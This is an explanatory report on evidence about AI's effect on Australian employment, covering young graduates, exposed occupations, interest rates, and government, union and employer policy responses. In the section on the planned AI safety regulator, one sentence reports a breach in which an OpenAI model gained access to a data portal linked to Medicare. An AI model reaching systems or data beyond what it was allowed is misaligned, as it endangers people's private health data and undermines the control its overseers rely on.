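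The timing of the fall in junior hiring does not establish whether AI caused it. The newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the fall to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, while Lambert and Schindler place the clear break in late 2022. An early start would be evidence against AI having started the decline, but AI could still have prolonged it. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end in 2025.

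### The United Kingdom and Denmark

Evidence from other countries is mixed. According to Lambert and Schindler, the economist Klein Teeselink found in 2025 that UK firms highly exposed to AI had reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. That resembles the American finding.

In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of who uses AI to official employment records. They found no significant fall in employment in the more exposed occupations, according to DEWR. The department noted that such studies generally cannot rule out that gains for some groups outweigh losses for others. The Danish result therefore does not show that beginners there have been unaffected.

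### Does Australia differ, or is it behind?

DEWR contrasted the growth in employment of Australians aged 20 to 24 with the weakness among young Americans. The totals differ, but they cannot show whether employment has fallen among young Australians in exposed jobs, as it has among young Americans. In the ADP data, total employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in exposed ones.

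In Australia, growth in young people's total employment could hide a larger fall in exposed occupations than in the United States, because a smaller share of young workers are in them. The department's figures imply that about 40% of workers aged 15 to 24 are in the two most-exposed fifths of occupations, compared with 57% of the young Americans in ADP's records. If young Australians' employment had fallen by 11% in those occupations and risen by 10% in the rest, as in the United States, it would still have grown by 1.6% overall. This is only an illustration, because the two countries' exposure scores and age groups differ, but it shows that growth in the total doesn't rule out a fall in the most exposed occupations.

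Some of the contrast may also come from comparing an Australian survey with American payroll records. America's survey shows only a small gap, and young Australian workers might have looked less secure in payroll data.

Australia may be following the United States with a delay. Gross's results for young workers and the 2025 fall in advertisements for graduate jobs exposed to AI give this some support. The recovery in graduate advertisements in early 2026 is evidence against it, although youth unemployment rose in March and April, after the department's data end. Australians already use AI heavily, so slow uptake is not an obvious reason for a delay.

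Australia may also be different because firms that struggle to find staff have less reason to cut their graduate intake, and the Australian labour market was still strong by historical standards in February 2026. If the strong labour market has protected graduates, that protection could disappear in a downturn, when it would be especially hard to tell the effect of AI from the effect of the downturn.

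Researchers could answer much of the question with the payroll records that DEWR may add to its monitoring if they counted new hires by age and occupation, as Brynjolfsson's team did. They would need to link the records to occupation data more recent than the 2021 Census, so that people who have graduated since then appear in the jobs they entered. Separate figures for each field of study would show whether, say, accounting graduates are doing worse than nursing graduates.

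Researchers would also need to know which employers use AI and which allow remote work. If AI is the cause, hiring of beginners should fall most at firms that use it to automate junior tasks, including firms where everyone works in the office. If remote work is the cause, hiring of beginners should fall most at firms where staff work from home, whether or not those firms use AI. A general slowdown should reduce hiring of beginners both in jobs exposed to AI and in other jobs, and that hiring should pick up when the economy recovers.

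## Do other Australian studies and later figures change the picture?

DEWR's data stop in February 2026. On the day the report came out, Women's Agenda objected that this missed the most important months, when employers moved from drafting tools to AI agents. The objection is stronger now, because unemployment had risen from 4.2% to 4.9% by October and the department's account of a resilient labour market is out of date. But no study published since has linked the rise to AI, and higher interest rates could explain much of it. Employment figures for each occupation would be the best test of AI's effect, but a change to the official survey interrupted them for months.

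### How much has the labour market weakened?

October's unemployment rate was the highest in five years, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics media release *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026). The table compares October with the dates DEWR used.

| | Pre-COVID average | November 2022 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
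| Unemployment rate, ages 15–24 | 12.2% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| Youth rate as a multiple of the overall rate | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| People aged 15 and over in work | 61.6% | 64.2% | 64.0% | 63.3% |

The first three columns come from DEWR's report, with the youth rates calculated from the gaps it published. Those columns show averages over several months, while October's figures cover a single month, so small differences mean little.

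ABS trend figures, which smooth out monthly noise, imply that the number of people in work rose by roughly 95,000 between February and October 2026, while the number of unemployed people rose by about 84,000. Nearly half of the people added to the labour force were therefore unemployed. The number of unemployed people had been rising since late 2022, by an average of 0.7% a month up to February 2026, and has risen by 1.5% a month since then. Employment growth has halved, and it nearly stopped after July.

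The unsmoothed figures look worse. Xinhua's *Australian unemployment rate rises to 5-year high* (2026) reports that employment fell by 39,300 in September and by 43,500 in October, when economists had expected a gain of 20,000. The ABS's *Largest fall in filled jobs in five years* (2026), published on 4 December, shows that filled jobs fell by 67,900, or about 0.4%, in the September quarter. That series counts jobs rather than people, and 11,000 of the lost jobs were second jobs.

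Some of October's rise in unemployment may reflect chance differences between samples. The ABS replaces about an eighth of its survey sample every month. *Labour Force, Australia, October 2026* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 5.1% for the households that joined in October and 4.5% for those that left after September. In a simple average, a difference of 0.6 percentage points in an eighth of the sample adds about 0.08 points to the overall rate, which rose by only about 0.12 points before rounding. The longer rise is harder to attribute to sampling, because the trend rate was 4.8%, half a point higher than a year earlier.

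### Have young people fared worse?

Unemployment has risen by more percentage points among young people than among everyone else, but by about the same proportion. The gap between the youth rate and the overall rate widened from 5.5 points in February to 6.4 in October. DEWR had cited the small gap as a sign that young people were holding up, but the gap has now returned most of the way to its pre-COVID average of 6.7.

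However, young people were between 2.2 and 2.3 times as likely as the whole labour force to be unemployed at every date in the table, including the decade before generative AI. If AI were shutting young people out of work across the economy, that ratio should have climbed. A stable ratio looks more like an ordinary slowdown. MacroBusiness, a financial news site, interpreted the October figures that way in *Is the RBA or AI killing the jobs market?* (2026), noting that young people are usually hit hardest by downturns.

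This is much less informative about young graduates. The youth rate mixes them with school leavers and with students looking for a few shifts a week, and only about a fifth of young workers are in the most-exposed occupations. A bad year for accounting graduates could easily have little visible effect on it. DEWR's own unemployment figure for graduates aged 20 to 24 dates from February.

### How widely do employers use AI?

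Women's Agenda also quoted DEWR as saying that AI "has not yet been deployed by a sufficient number of employers", and found this hard to reconcile with companies' own rhetoric. DEWR was more tentative than the quotation suggests. It offered low adoption as one possible explanation if AI turned out not to be reducing employment.

Later evidence makes that explanation plausible. Grattan (2026), in *Can AI fix Australia's productivity flatline?*, described a paper that Treasury, the federal economics ministry, had prepared for the Treasurer. The paper reported that two-thirds of Australian businesses said in a survey that they had adopted AI in some form, but fewer than 10% called their adoption significant. The two-thirds includes firms where a few people draft emails with a chatbot, while firms using the agents that worried Women's Agenda would presumably be in the smaller group.

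National Australia Bank's *Australian economy getting real about AI* found narrower use among small and medium-sized firms, with 42% using AI and another 14% planning to. About two-thirds of firms in fields such as real estate and accounting used it, compared with 21% to 35% in manufacturing, retail and transport. Accounting and real estate firms employ many clerks and receptionists, so adoption is higher in some of the workplaces where women in exposed jobs work.

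Treasury and NAB were counting firms that use AI, which is closer to the point than an exposure score. But a count of users doesn't show what happened to their staff. The August survey by the Australian Bureau of Statistics, in which about 4% of businesses said AI had reduced their vacancies, comes closer, and the answers varied by industry:

| Industry | Businesses reporting fewer vacancies because of AI |
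|---|---|
| Information media and telecommunications | 16% |
| Wholesale trade | 8% |
| Manufacturing | 6% |

In electricity, gas, water and waste services, 10% of businesses said AI had increased their vacancies. The data centre boom may be one reason, since all data centres need power and many need water. Treasury counted 162 operating centres in March and about 130 more proposed.

About 8% of employers thought AI would reduce their vacancies over the following 12 months, twice the share that reported a reduction in August. Another 1% expected an increase, and about two-thirds expected no effect. The remaining quarter or so gave none of these answers, so many employers may not know what to expect.

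The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the central bank, hears much the same in its regular interviews with firms. Sarah Hunter, its assistant governor for economics, said in November that AI had not yet affected most firms' headcount and that they did not expect it to over the next year (reproduced in MacroBusiness, *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs*, 2026). Because her statement is about most firms, it could still be true if a handful of large banks and telecommunications companies cut thousands of clerical jobs. The firms' expectations also cover only the next year. In an RBA study published a year earlier, which surveyed more than 100 medium and large firms, they expected their technology investments, particularly in AI, to save labour over the long term.

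DEWR also cites a 2026 study of firms that adopt AI, in which Mason and colleagues at CSIRO, the national science agency, found no negative effects. Such studies can make AI's effects look better than they are, because a growing company is more likely to have money for new software and would have been hiring anyway.

### What has happened in exposed occupations?

The RBA has now built a monitoring tool much like DEWR's, with much the same results. Major, an economist at the bank, published it on 9 November 2026 as a staff note that does not necessarily reflect the bank's views. He sorted occupations by JSA's automation scores and compared their outcomes with those in November 2022. Unlike DEWR, he weighted his exposure groups by employment. The tool tracks exposed occupations, as well as young workers and graduates, because early damage to these groups might not show up in national totals.

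Major found little evidence that AI had materially disrupted the labour market, but he did find tentative signs of weaker outcomes in more exposed occupations, particularly for younger workers. Hunter drew on this kind of analysis in her speech, which Robson's *How to use the RBA’s predictions to get ahead of the curve* says she gave the same day. She described weaker job advertising and employment in exposed occupations and stronger growth where AI has had less impact, again mainly among the young. She called the differences modest and said it was too early to attribute them to AI.

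NAB's economists reached a similar view. They classed about 15% of Australian jobs as highly or significantly exposed and found early evidence of slower employment growth in more exposed occupations since late 2022. Sally Auld, the bank's chief economist, said it was difficult to attribute the change solely to AI. The 15% figure is compatible with the 27% of workers in DEWR's most-exposed fifth, because the two groups start at different points on the scale.

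DEWR, the RBA and NAB all describe the same labour market, so their findings are not three independent confirmations of a slowdown. Major also used the same JSA exposure scores as DEWR, whose result was no longer statistically significant on either of the two alternative measures. His note therefore shows that the pattern holds when occupations are grouped differently, but not that JSA's scores picked out the right occupations. None of the three comparisons includes data on which employers use AI. Gross's payroll study has some information on this and remains the better Australian evidence on young workers. SEEK found that demand has held up better in jobs AI can assist, which suggests that exposure can also help workers.

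Treasury's paper argues that AI could have a bigger impact on high-skilled, non-routine desk work than earlier technologies, which mostly automated physical and routine jobs. JSA's scores, by contrast, point to routine clerical work. If Treasury is right, graduates face more risk than DEWR's ranking implies, though Treasury expects AI to assist some of these workers and replace others.

Treasury broadly agrees with others that AI's effects on the labour market have been limited so far, but it expects them to accelerate and says the eventual effects are likely to be "profound". Its productivity scenarios show how uncertain that is. It assumes that labour productivity will grow by 1.2% a year in the long run, but thinks rapid AI innovation could raise this to between 1.5% and 2%, while slow progress and other drags could reduce it to between 0.5% and 0.8%. Over a decade, growth at the midpoint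 of the higher range would raise output per hour by about 19%, compared with about 7% at the midpoint of the lower range.

### Interest rates or AI?

Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation for the weakness since February, and the timing is consistent with that. InvestingLive's *RBA’s Sarah Hunter says labour market tight, inflation to stay above target* (2026) described a tight labour market in February. Unemployment was 4.1%, inflation was above the RBA's target of 2% to 3%, and the governor was warning that rates might have to rise further. Then the war in Iran pushed up oil prices. In March RBA assistant governor Chris Kent said the shock could require tighter policy, according to Trading Economics' *Inflation Risks Keep RBA Cautious on Policy Easing*. By late November NAB expected growth to slow as higher rates affected households and businesses, and forecast that unemployment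 would rise in 2027.

The RBA also expected unemployment to rise, though not this quickly. Its early November forecasts had the rate reaching 4.7% in December and 5.0% only in mid-2028, as Xinhua noted. The rate was already 4.9% in October. It would be a mistake to attribute the difference to AI, because forecasters often misjudge how strongly interest rate rises will affect the economy, and a single month's figure is noisy.

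The industries that are advertising fewer jobs offer a partial test. Higher rates should hurt businesses that depend on household spending, while AI should hurt those that do a lot of desk work. The ABS's *Job vacancies fall again in August 2026* (2026) reports these changes over the three months to August:

| Industry | Change in vacancies |
|---|---|
| Retail trade | +24.5% |
| Financial and insurance services | +14.1% |
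| Professional, scientific and technical services | −17.3% |
| Wholesale trade | −18.0% |
| All industries | −0.9% |

Vacancies fell steeply in professional services but rose in retail. That is hard to explain by interest rates alone, and it is roughly the pattern AI might produce. But vacancies also rose in finance, which Treasury lists among the heaviest adopters of AI. Wholesalers had the biggest fall and were more likely than most to blame AI, yet only 8% of them did. Vacancies in a single industry can also change a lot in one quarter. Industry figures are a poor guide to occupations too, since a building company employs receptionists and a law firm employs cleaners.

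The total unemployment figures cannot show which of the two explanations is right, because the rise is small. Unemployment has risen by 84,000 people since February, which equals about 2% of the roughly four million people working in the most-exposed fifth of occupations, or 0.6% of all workers. The entire rise could therefore come from a modest loss of exposed jobs, if none of those workers found other work, or from a slight weakening across the whole job market.

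The effects of AI and interest rates on jobs may also be linked. Hunter warned that the AI investment boom could push up inflation and interest rates before it raises productivity, according to ActionForex's *RBA's Hunter Warns AI Boom Could Lift Inflation and Interest Rates* (2026). If that happened, a shop assistant could lose a job partly because of AI, even though no software could do the job and no exposure score would predict the loss.

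The distinction affects what the RBA should do. If high interest rates have merely reduced spending, cutting them should bring people back to work. But if AI has displaced typists who lack the skills for the jobs on offer, it may have raised the NAIRU, the lowest unemployment rate an economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. Lower interest rates would then do more to raise prices than to employ typists. Major gives this as a reason to monitor AI's effects.

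### When will there be new figures by occupation?

As of early December, the department does not appear to have published the first of its planned quarterly updates.

Two changes at the ABS caused the delay. Between April and August 2026 the bureau overhauled the survey behind most of DEWR's figures, as set out in its *Modernising the Labour Force Survey*. Some industry and occupation data became temporarily unavailable during the overhaul, according to Jobs and Skills Australia's *Strong growth in care, education and professional roles*. The bureau is also switching from ANZSCO to the new Occupation Standard Classification for Australia (OSCA). Jobs and Skills Australia said in its *Occupation and Industry Profiles* that it would not update its ANZSCO figures again.

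The ABS resumed releasing detailed survey data on 23 October with a dataset running to September 2026, described in its *Labour Force Survey* (2026). This gives the department seven more months of data, covering much of the period that Women's Agenda said was missing, though using it will take some work.

The exposure scores are for the old occupations, so researchers have to convert them to the new ones. Suppose a new occupation draws 60% of its workers from an old one that scored 0.70 and 40% from one that scored 0.30. A weighted average gives it 0.54, even if all of its tasks are of the kind that scored 0.70. Scoring the new task lists directly would avoid this problem.

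A break in the employment figures would be a bigger problem. If the new list moved 2% of the workers in highly exposed occupations into other occupations, employment in exposed jobs would appear to drop by 2% overnight, as much as the whole shortfall DEWR estimated over more than three years. To prevent this, the department needs to convert the old figures to the new list before comparing them with later ones. The 2021 Census can help, because the ABS had already published its occupation data under ANZSCO and planned to release them under OSCA in September 2026. Researchers can use the two versions to see how the workers in each old occupation are spread across the new ones.

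Changes to the questions may make the measures closest to the public debate less reliable. The ABS now asks about a person's last job and highest qualification in a supplementary survey, in their eighth month of taking part. DEWR used last jobs to calculate unemployment among people from exposed occupations, and qualifications to follow young graduates. If only about an eighth of the sample answers these questions in any month, the department may have to combine many months for a reliable figure. The ABS's *Update on the Labour Force Modernisation and future release plans* also warns that detailed data from the changeover may be more variable than usual. A small movement in the first update of these measures could easily come from the survey changes.

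Better evidence on new graduates will take longer. The ABS expects to publish occupation data from the 2026 Census in October 2027. Researchers could then repeat Gross's study with people who finished their degrees after ChatGPT's release.

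## What are the government, unions and others doing about it?

The federal government has set up a forum with employers and unions, begun a review of workplace law and paid for training in AI skills. As of early December 2026, none of this has given workers a new legal right when an employer hands their tasks to AI. Unions want such rights, while employer groups warn that too much regulation would hold back productivity. Several of the proposals would make sense even if AI is not the reason for slow growth in exposed occupations.

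### How ministers presented the findings

Employment Minister Amanda Rishworth previewed the findings in April 2026, ten weeks before the report came out, in a speech published as *AFR Workforce Summit, Sydney*. She said that outcomes for young graduates had been positive and that the mix of jobs was not changing faster than usual. She also mentioned "a slight softening" in the growth of highly exposed occupations, "like filing clerks or keyboard operators", and cautioned that the data were not predictive. This was a fair summary, apart from the examples. Employment in both jobs had held steady, so call centre workers, whose numbers had fallen, would have been a better example.

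DEWR's July media release was more emphatic, saying that the report had found "no significant impact on overall employment growth". The department had found no sign of upheaval in the national figures, but it had not measured AI's impact on overall employment. The release also reported that exposed occupations had grown more slowly, and repeated the department's suggestion that longer-term changes might be the reason.

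The release left out the model's estimate of a 2% shortfall, the rise in unemployment among people from exposed jobs, and the department's view that its results justified continued monitoring. Leaving out the estimate is defensible because it is so fragile, and Rishworth did say that AI "could yet reshape the jobs market".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese simplified the findings further a week later. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said the department had found that some roles were changing, graduate employment was high and technology jobs were growing. He did not mention the slower growth in exposed occupations. He also called the analysis "real-time", although its employment data ended in February.

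None of these statements mentioned women's exposure to AI. The government had raised the subject in March, before the report, in its response to a parliamentary inquiry into digital technology at work. In a passage about training, the response listed women first among the groups "at higher risk of disruption", followed by First Nations people, mature-aged workers, people with disability and people in regional areas (Australian Government, 2026). It did not list graduates, and it gave no figures for any group.

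### What can the government's measures do?

| Measure | What it can do about AI and jobs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Plan | Sets priorities, including training and a review of workplace law | Released in December 2025 |
| Response to the House of Representatives committee | Explains how existing law applies to AI | Published in March 2026 |
| AI Employment and Workplaces Forum | Advises ministers and drafts guidance for employers | First ministerial meeting in April 2026 |
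| Review of gaps in workplace law | Could recommend new duties for employers | Apparently unpublished |
| Office of AI | Coordinates ministers and designs standards for data centres and copyright | Created in July 2026, with legislation planned for early 2027 |
| AI safety regulator | Would enforce safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI | Announced in November 2026, not yet legislated |

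The National AI Plan relies mainly on laws that apply whatever technology an employer uses. The law firm HFW described this as a retreat from the mandatory guardrails the government had earlier considered. The House committee had wanted more, and recommended reviewing and reforming the Privacy Act and the Fair Work Act, the main national workplace law, according to Baker McKenzie's *Risky business*.

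In its March response, the government said employers already have to consult staff about significant workplace changes, which could include new AI systems, and about dismissals of 15 or more people. The usual redundancy provisions apply when AI is the reason for a dismissal, and employers remain responsible for decisions they leave to software. The government did not commit to changing the Fair Work Act, and said there was "currently little evidence of significant effects from AI" on the job market.

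The review is examining whether those laws are adequate. It is part of a wider "gap analysis" that Treasurer Jim Chalmers announced in August 2025, as Shteyman reported in *Canaries in AI coalmine still chirping, jobs data shows*. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces*, a set of papers released under freedom-of-information law, shows that the review covers consultation, redundancy, discrimination, surveillance and the intensity of work. In April 2026 officials planned to consult employers and unions and then publish the review. A ministerial brief from May described the work as still in progress, and the department does not appear to have published the review since.

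The forum brings Rishworth together with the secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) and the heads of groups such as the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Industry Group. The government directory entry *AI Employment and Workplaces Forum* classes it as an advisory body with no statutory basis, so it cannot compel employers to do anything. Rishworth said no participant should have a veto, according to MLex's *Australian government announces AI workplace regulation talks* (2026). The forum chose five themes: trust, capability, transparency, safety and productivity. In a later speech, *Future Skills Organisation AI Forum*, Rishworth said it had been drafting guidance on how to introduce AI in a way that workers trust. The guidance will not bind employers, though it may help those who want to involve their staff.

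The two newest bodies have little to do with job losses. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* lists copyright protection among the office's main tasks, along with energy and water rules for large data centres. The office also coordinates other ministers' work, but Albanese left talks about AI in the workplace to Rishworth.

With the planned regulator, the government is returning to mandatory rules, though only for developers. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies making the most advanced models will have to allow independent evaluations, maintain security controls and notify the government of incidents. The announcement followed a breach in June, when an OpenAI model gained access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The developers' new duties would not affect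 whether a bank uses their models to replace clerks.

### What do unions want?

The Australian Services Union (ASU), most of whose members are women, surveyed its members about AI in 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 survey, 43% of respondents thought AI could make their job redundant within ten years (Page 2026, *Women at more risk of AI disruption at work*). The share expecting AI to change their role significantly within three years rose from 39.9% in 2025 to 51.3% in 2026 (McNamara 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*).

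About 78.5% used AI at work, but only 32.5% of workplaces offered training in it and 33.2% had consulted staff about it. If these are all shares of respondents, at least 46% used AI in a workplace that offered no AI training.

Page's article does not give the number of respondents. The survey covers union members, not all Australian workers, and members who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The figures for training and consultation also seem to come from members' answers, not a count of employers. The 43% measures how insecure these workers feel, which matters for the forum's work on trust, but it isn't evidence of how many jobs AI will eliminate.

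The ASU wants government and employers to pay for a large national training programme. It also wants changes to awards, which set minimum pay and conditions for each type of job, so that they reward the judgement and teamwork that remain when AI takes over routine work. The union has separately asked for six months' extra paid notice for workers dismissed because of AI, and the ACTU has argued for a four-day week, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

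Both organisations have taken their case to the joint select committee on AI, which parliament appointed on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). In November, the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, asked the committee for enforceable rights and a regulator to oversee AI in workplaces. The ACTU wants these in place before large American developers are allowed to train models in Australia, as Sugue (2026) reported in *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*.

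Donnelly's main example was National Australia Bank (NAB), which had just announced 2,500 job cuts. She said that managers had refused to tell the union whether AI was involved, and that the chief executive, Andrew Irvine, had then told the media there was no connection. A few days later, the ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* added the example of Qantas, which was cutting and outsourcing 850 jobs while expanding its use of AI. Outsourced work still has to be done, whether by people or AI, so this is not a clear case of replacement either. Even if AI caused all 3,350 cuts, they would equal less than 0.1% of the roughly four million people in the most-exposed fifth of occupations. The cases are better evidence of how hard it is for workers to find out why their jobs are being cut.

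### What do employers and women's advocates want?

Employer groups have mostly argued against new rules. They warn that over-regulation would threaten AI's potential productivity gains. People Matters' *Australia urged to act on workplace AI as legal gaps widen* reports a business warning that over-regulation could deter investment. HCAMag's *Navigating the evolving landscape of AI regulation in Australian workplaces* disputes the unions' claim that existing workplace law doesn't cover AI.

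The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the House committee that every wave of automation in the past two centuries had increased total employment, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3*. In her April speech, Rishworth described the English weavers displaced by mechanised looms. Living standards eventually rose, but weavers' average wages in Lancashire fell by almost half in a decade, and many never recovered their earlier position. Total employment in Australia could likewise grow even if some displaced workers, such as a 55-year-old payroll clerk, never find comparable work.

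Risse and Stephenson, who advocate for women, found that women dominate the most automatable occupations. In an article that Switzer republished, they therefore ask the Office of AI to analyse how its policies and decisions affect women and men. They also want a system that identifies which of clerical workers' skills other employers need and matches those workers to new jobs.

### A stronger duty to consult

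The government says employers already have a duty to consult workers. Asked in *Television interview* what rights workers would have before an employer introduced AI, Rishworth pointed to the Fair Work Act's rules on major changes. She preferred voluntary good practice but said legislation was "always an option if things are not working".

The existing duty has gaps that matter for exposed occupations. A firm could introduce AI tools one at a time and leave vacancies unfilled without ever making a change it regards as significant or dismissing 15 people at once. The accounting firm that halves its graduate intake without dismissing anyone is one example. The government monitors job losses from AI through notices of large dismissals, so it could miss the same firms. A duty to consult before any substantial use of AI would partly close this gap for existing staff, including the women who do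 most clerical work. It would do little for applicants, although the clearest Australian signs of weakness are in the hiring of young people.

The case for this proposal does not depend on AI having caused the slowdown, since workers may have useful views on a new system whether or not it threatens their jobs. The current rule on large dismissals covers economic, technological and structural reasons, so an employer cannot avoid it by denying that AI was involved. The ASU's proposal for extra notice would be much easier to avoid, because it would apply only to dismissals caused by AI. Employers would have a strong reason to blame something else when six months' pay for each worker depended on the cause, and disputes like the one at NAB would become common.

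Rishworth's best argument for consultation is research by Jobs and Skills Australia, which found that businesses get the best return on AI when they involve workers in introducing it. Consultation may not be the cause of the better return, since well-run firms may be more likely both to consult and to profit. Opponents of a new duty to consult can also ask why the law should require something that is already profitable. Unions answer that most employers still don't consult workers, and the ASU's figure of 33.2% supports them, at least among its own members.

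A wider duty may come through safety law instead. A review of Australia's model work safety laws recommended stronger consultation rights and a national strategy covering AI, surveillance and work intensity, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). These changes could help people whose jobs become more stressful, but safety law is poorly suited to deciding how many clerks a firm should employ.

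### Retraining for clerical workers

Retraining has the strongest case of the four proposals because clerical work's share of employment was falling long before ChatGPT. A receptionist who needs a new occupation needs it whether the cause is AI, older software or a weak economy. Retraining also reaches women in exposed jobs without requiring proof that AI affects them differently from men.

Most of the training on offer, though, teaches people to use AI, which may help them keep their current jobs but does not qualify them for different ones. The government is funding a million free places in a short online course based on its guidance for adopting AI responsibly. Vocational colleges are adding AI skills to their courses, and the public service now requires basic AI training for staff in most agencies.

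Rishworth cited London School of Economics research to show the benefits of such training. Employees who had received AI training saved 11 hours a week, compared with five for those without it. Training may not explain the whole difference, because employers may have trained the people with the most to gain. The time savings could also put clerks' jobs at risk. If ten full-time clerks on 38-hour weeks each saved 11 hours, they would free up 110 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. Unless the employer had more work for them, it could manage with about seven clerks.

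Moving people to other occupations is harder, because the usual next step from many exposed jobs is into work that Jobs and Skills Australia did not class as growing. Training therefore has to prepare people for jobs outside those usual paths, and Risse and Stephenson's matching system would be a sensible way to identify them. The government's Career Pathfinder, an app that suggests moves from low-demand to high-demand careers, is a modest start. However, it doesn't cover living costs during training, and the American research on adaptability suggests that clerical workers often have few savings.

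Unions, employers and ministers disagree more about who should pay for retraining than about whether to do it. Rishworth says businesses have a responsibility to train their current staff instead of replacing them, while the ASU wants government to share the cost. The main risk is that public money pays for courses that employers would have provided anyway, or that lead to jobs AI can soon do too.

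### Gender analysis of AI policy

The federal government already requires a gender analysis of every new policy proposal, so Risse and Stephenson are asking it to apply an existing rule to a new office. Their argument is based on women's concentration in clerical work, which the data clearly show, and does not require proof that women have already lost jobs to AI.

A gender analysis is useful only if it changes decisions, and the Office of AI's main decisions concern data centres and copyright. For data centres, the analysis would show that the investment boom creates few openings for displaced receptionists. Building them creates work for electricians and other tradespeople, most of whom are men in occupations with little exposure to AI. Rishworth has suggested that developers set targets for employing women in construction and operation. Women who already have the right skills would benefit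 first, so clerical workers would also need training.

The best argument against a separate gender analysis comes from DEWR's reasoning. If AI affects women only through their occupations, a policy that helps receptionists and general clerks will reach mostly women without mentioning them, and would also help the men in those jobs. But this holds only if men and women in the same occupation can make equal use of the help. A full-time course may suit a clerk without children and be useless to one who works part-time around school hours. Gender analysis could catch such problems early and at little cost. DEWR could help by publishing employment by gender for each exposure group, which it has not yet done.

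### Protecting entry-level jobs

Proposals to protect entry-level hiring are much less developed. Donnelly asked the committee to make sure young workers can build meaningful careers, and the government has a $47 million programme to train graduates for jobs in AI and other emerging technologies. Rishworth has also suggested that data centre developers set minimum amounts of work for apprentices, which would help future electricians more than accounting graduates or young people seeking a first office job.

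A wage subsidy for hiring beginners would be more direct, but it could be expensive. Suppose the accounting firm that has cut its graduate intake from ten to five would hire seven with a subsidy. The government would then subsidise seven wages to create two extra jobs. A quota would avoid that cost but force firms to hire people they may not need, and employer groups would presumably oppose it for the same reasons they oppose other regulation.

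Unlike retraining, this kind of protection depends heavily on what is causing the weakness. If the economy has merely slowed, a temporary subsidy could support graduates until hiring recovers. If remote work has made beginners harder to train, funding supervision would help more than a rule about AI. If AI is steadily replacing beginners' tasks, a short subsidy would only delay the problem, and firms and universities would need new ways to give people the experience that junior jobs used to provide. The Australian evidence does not yet favour one explanation strongly enough to justify a large permanent scheme, but it is enough to justify collecting figures on new hires by age and occupation, which would show which scheme to choose.
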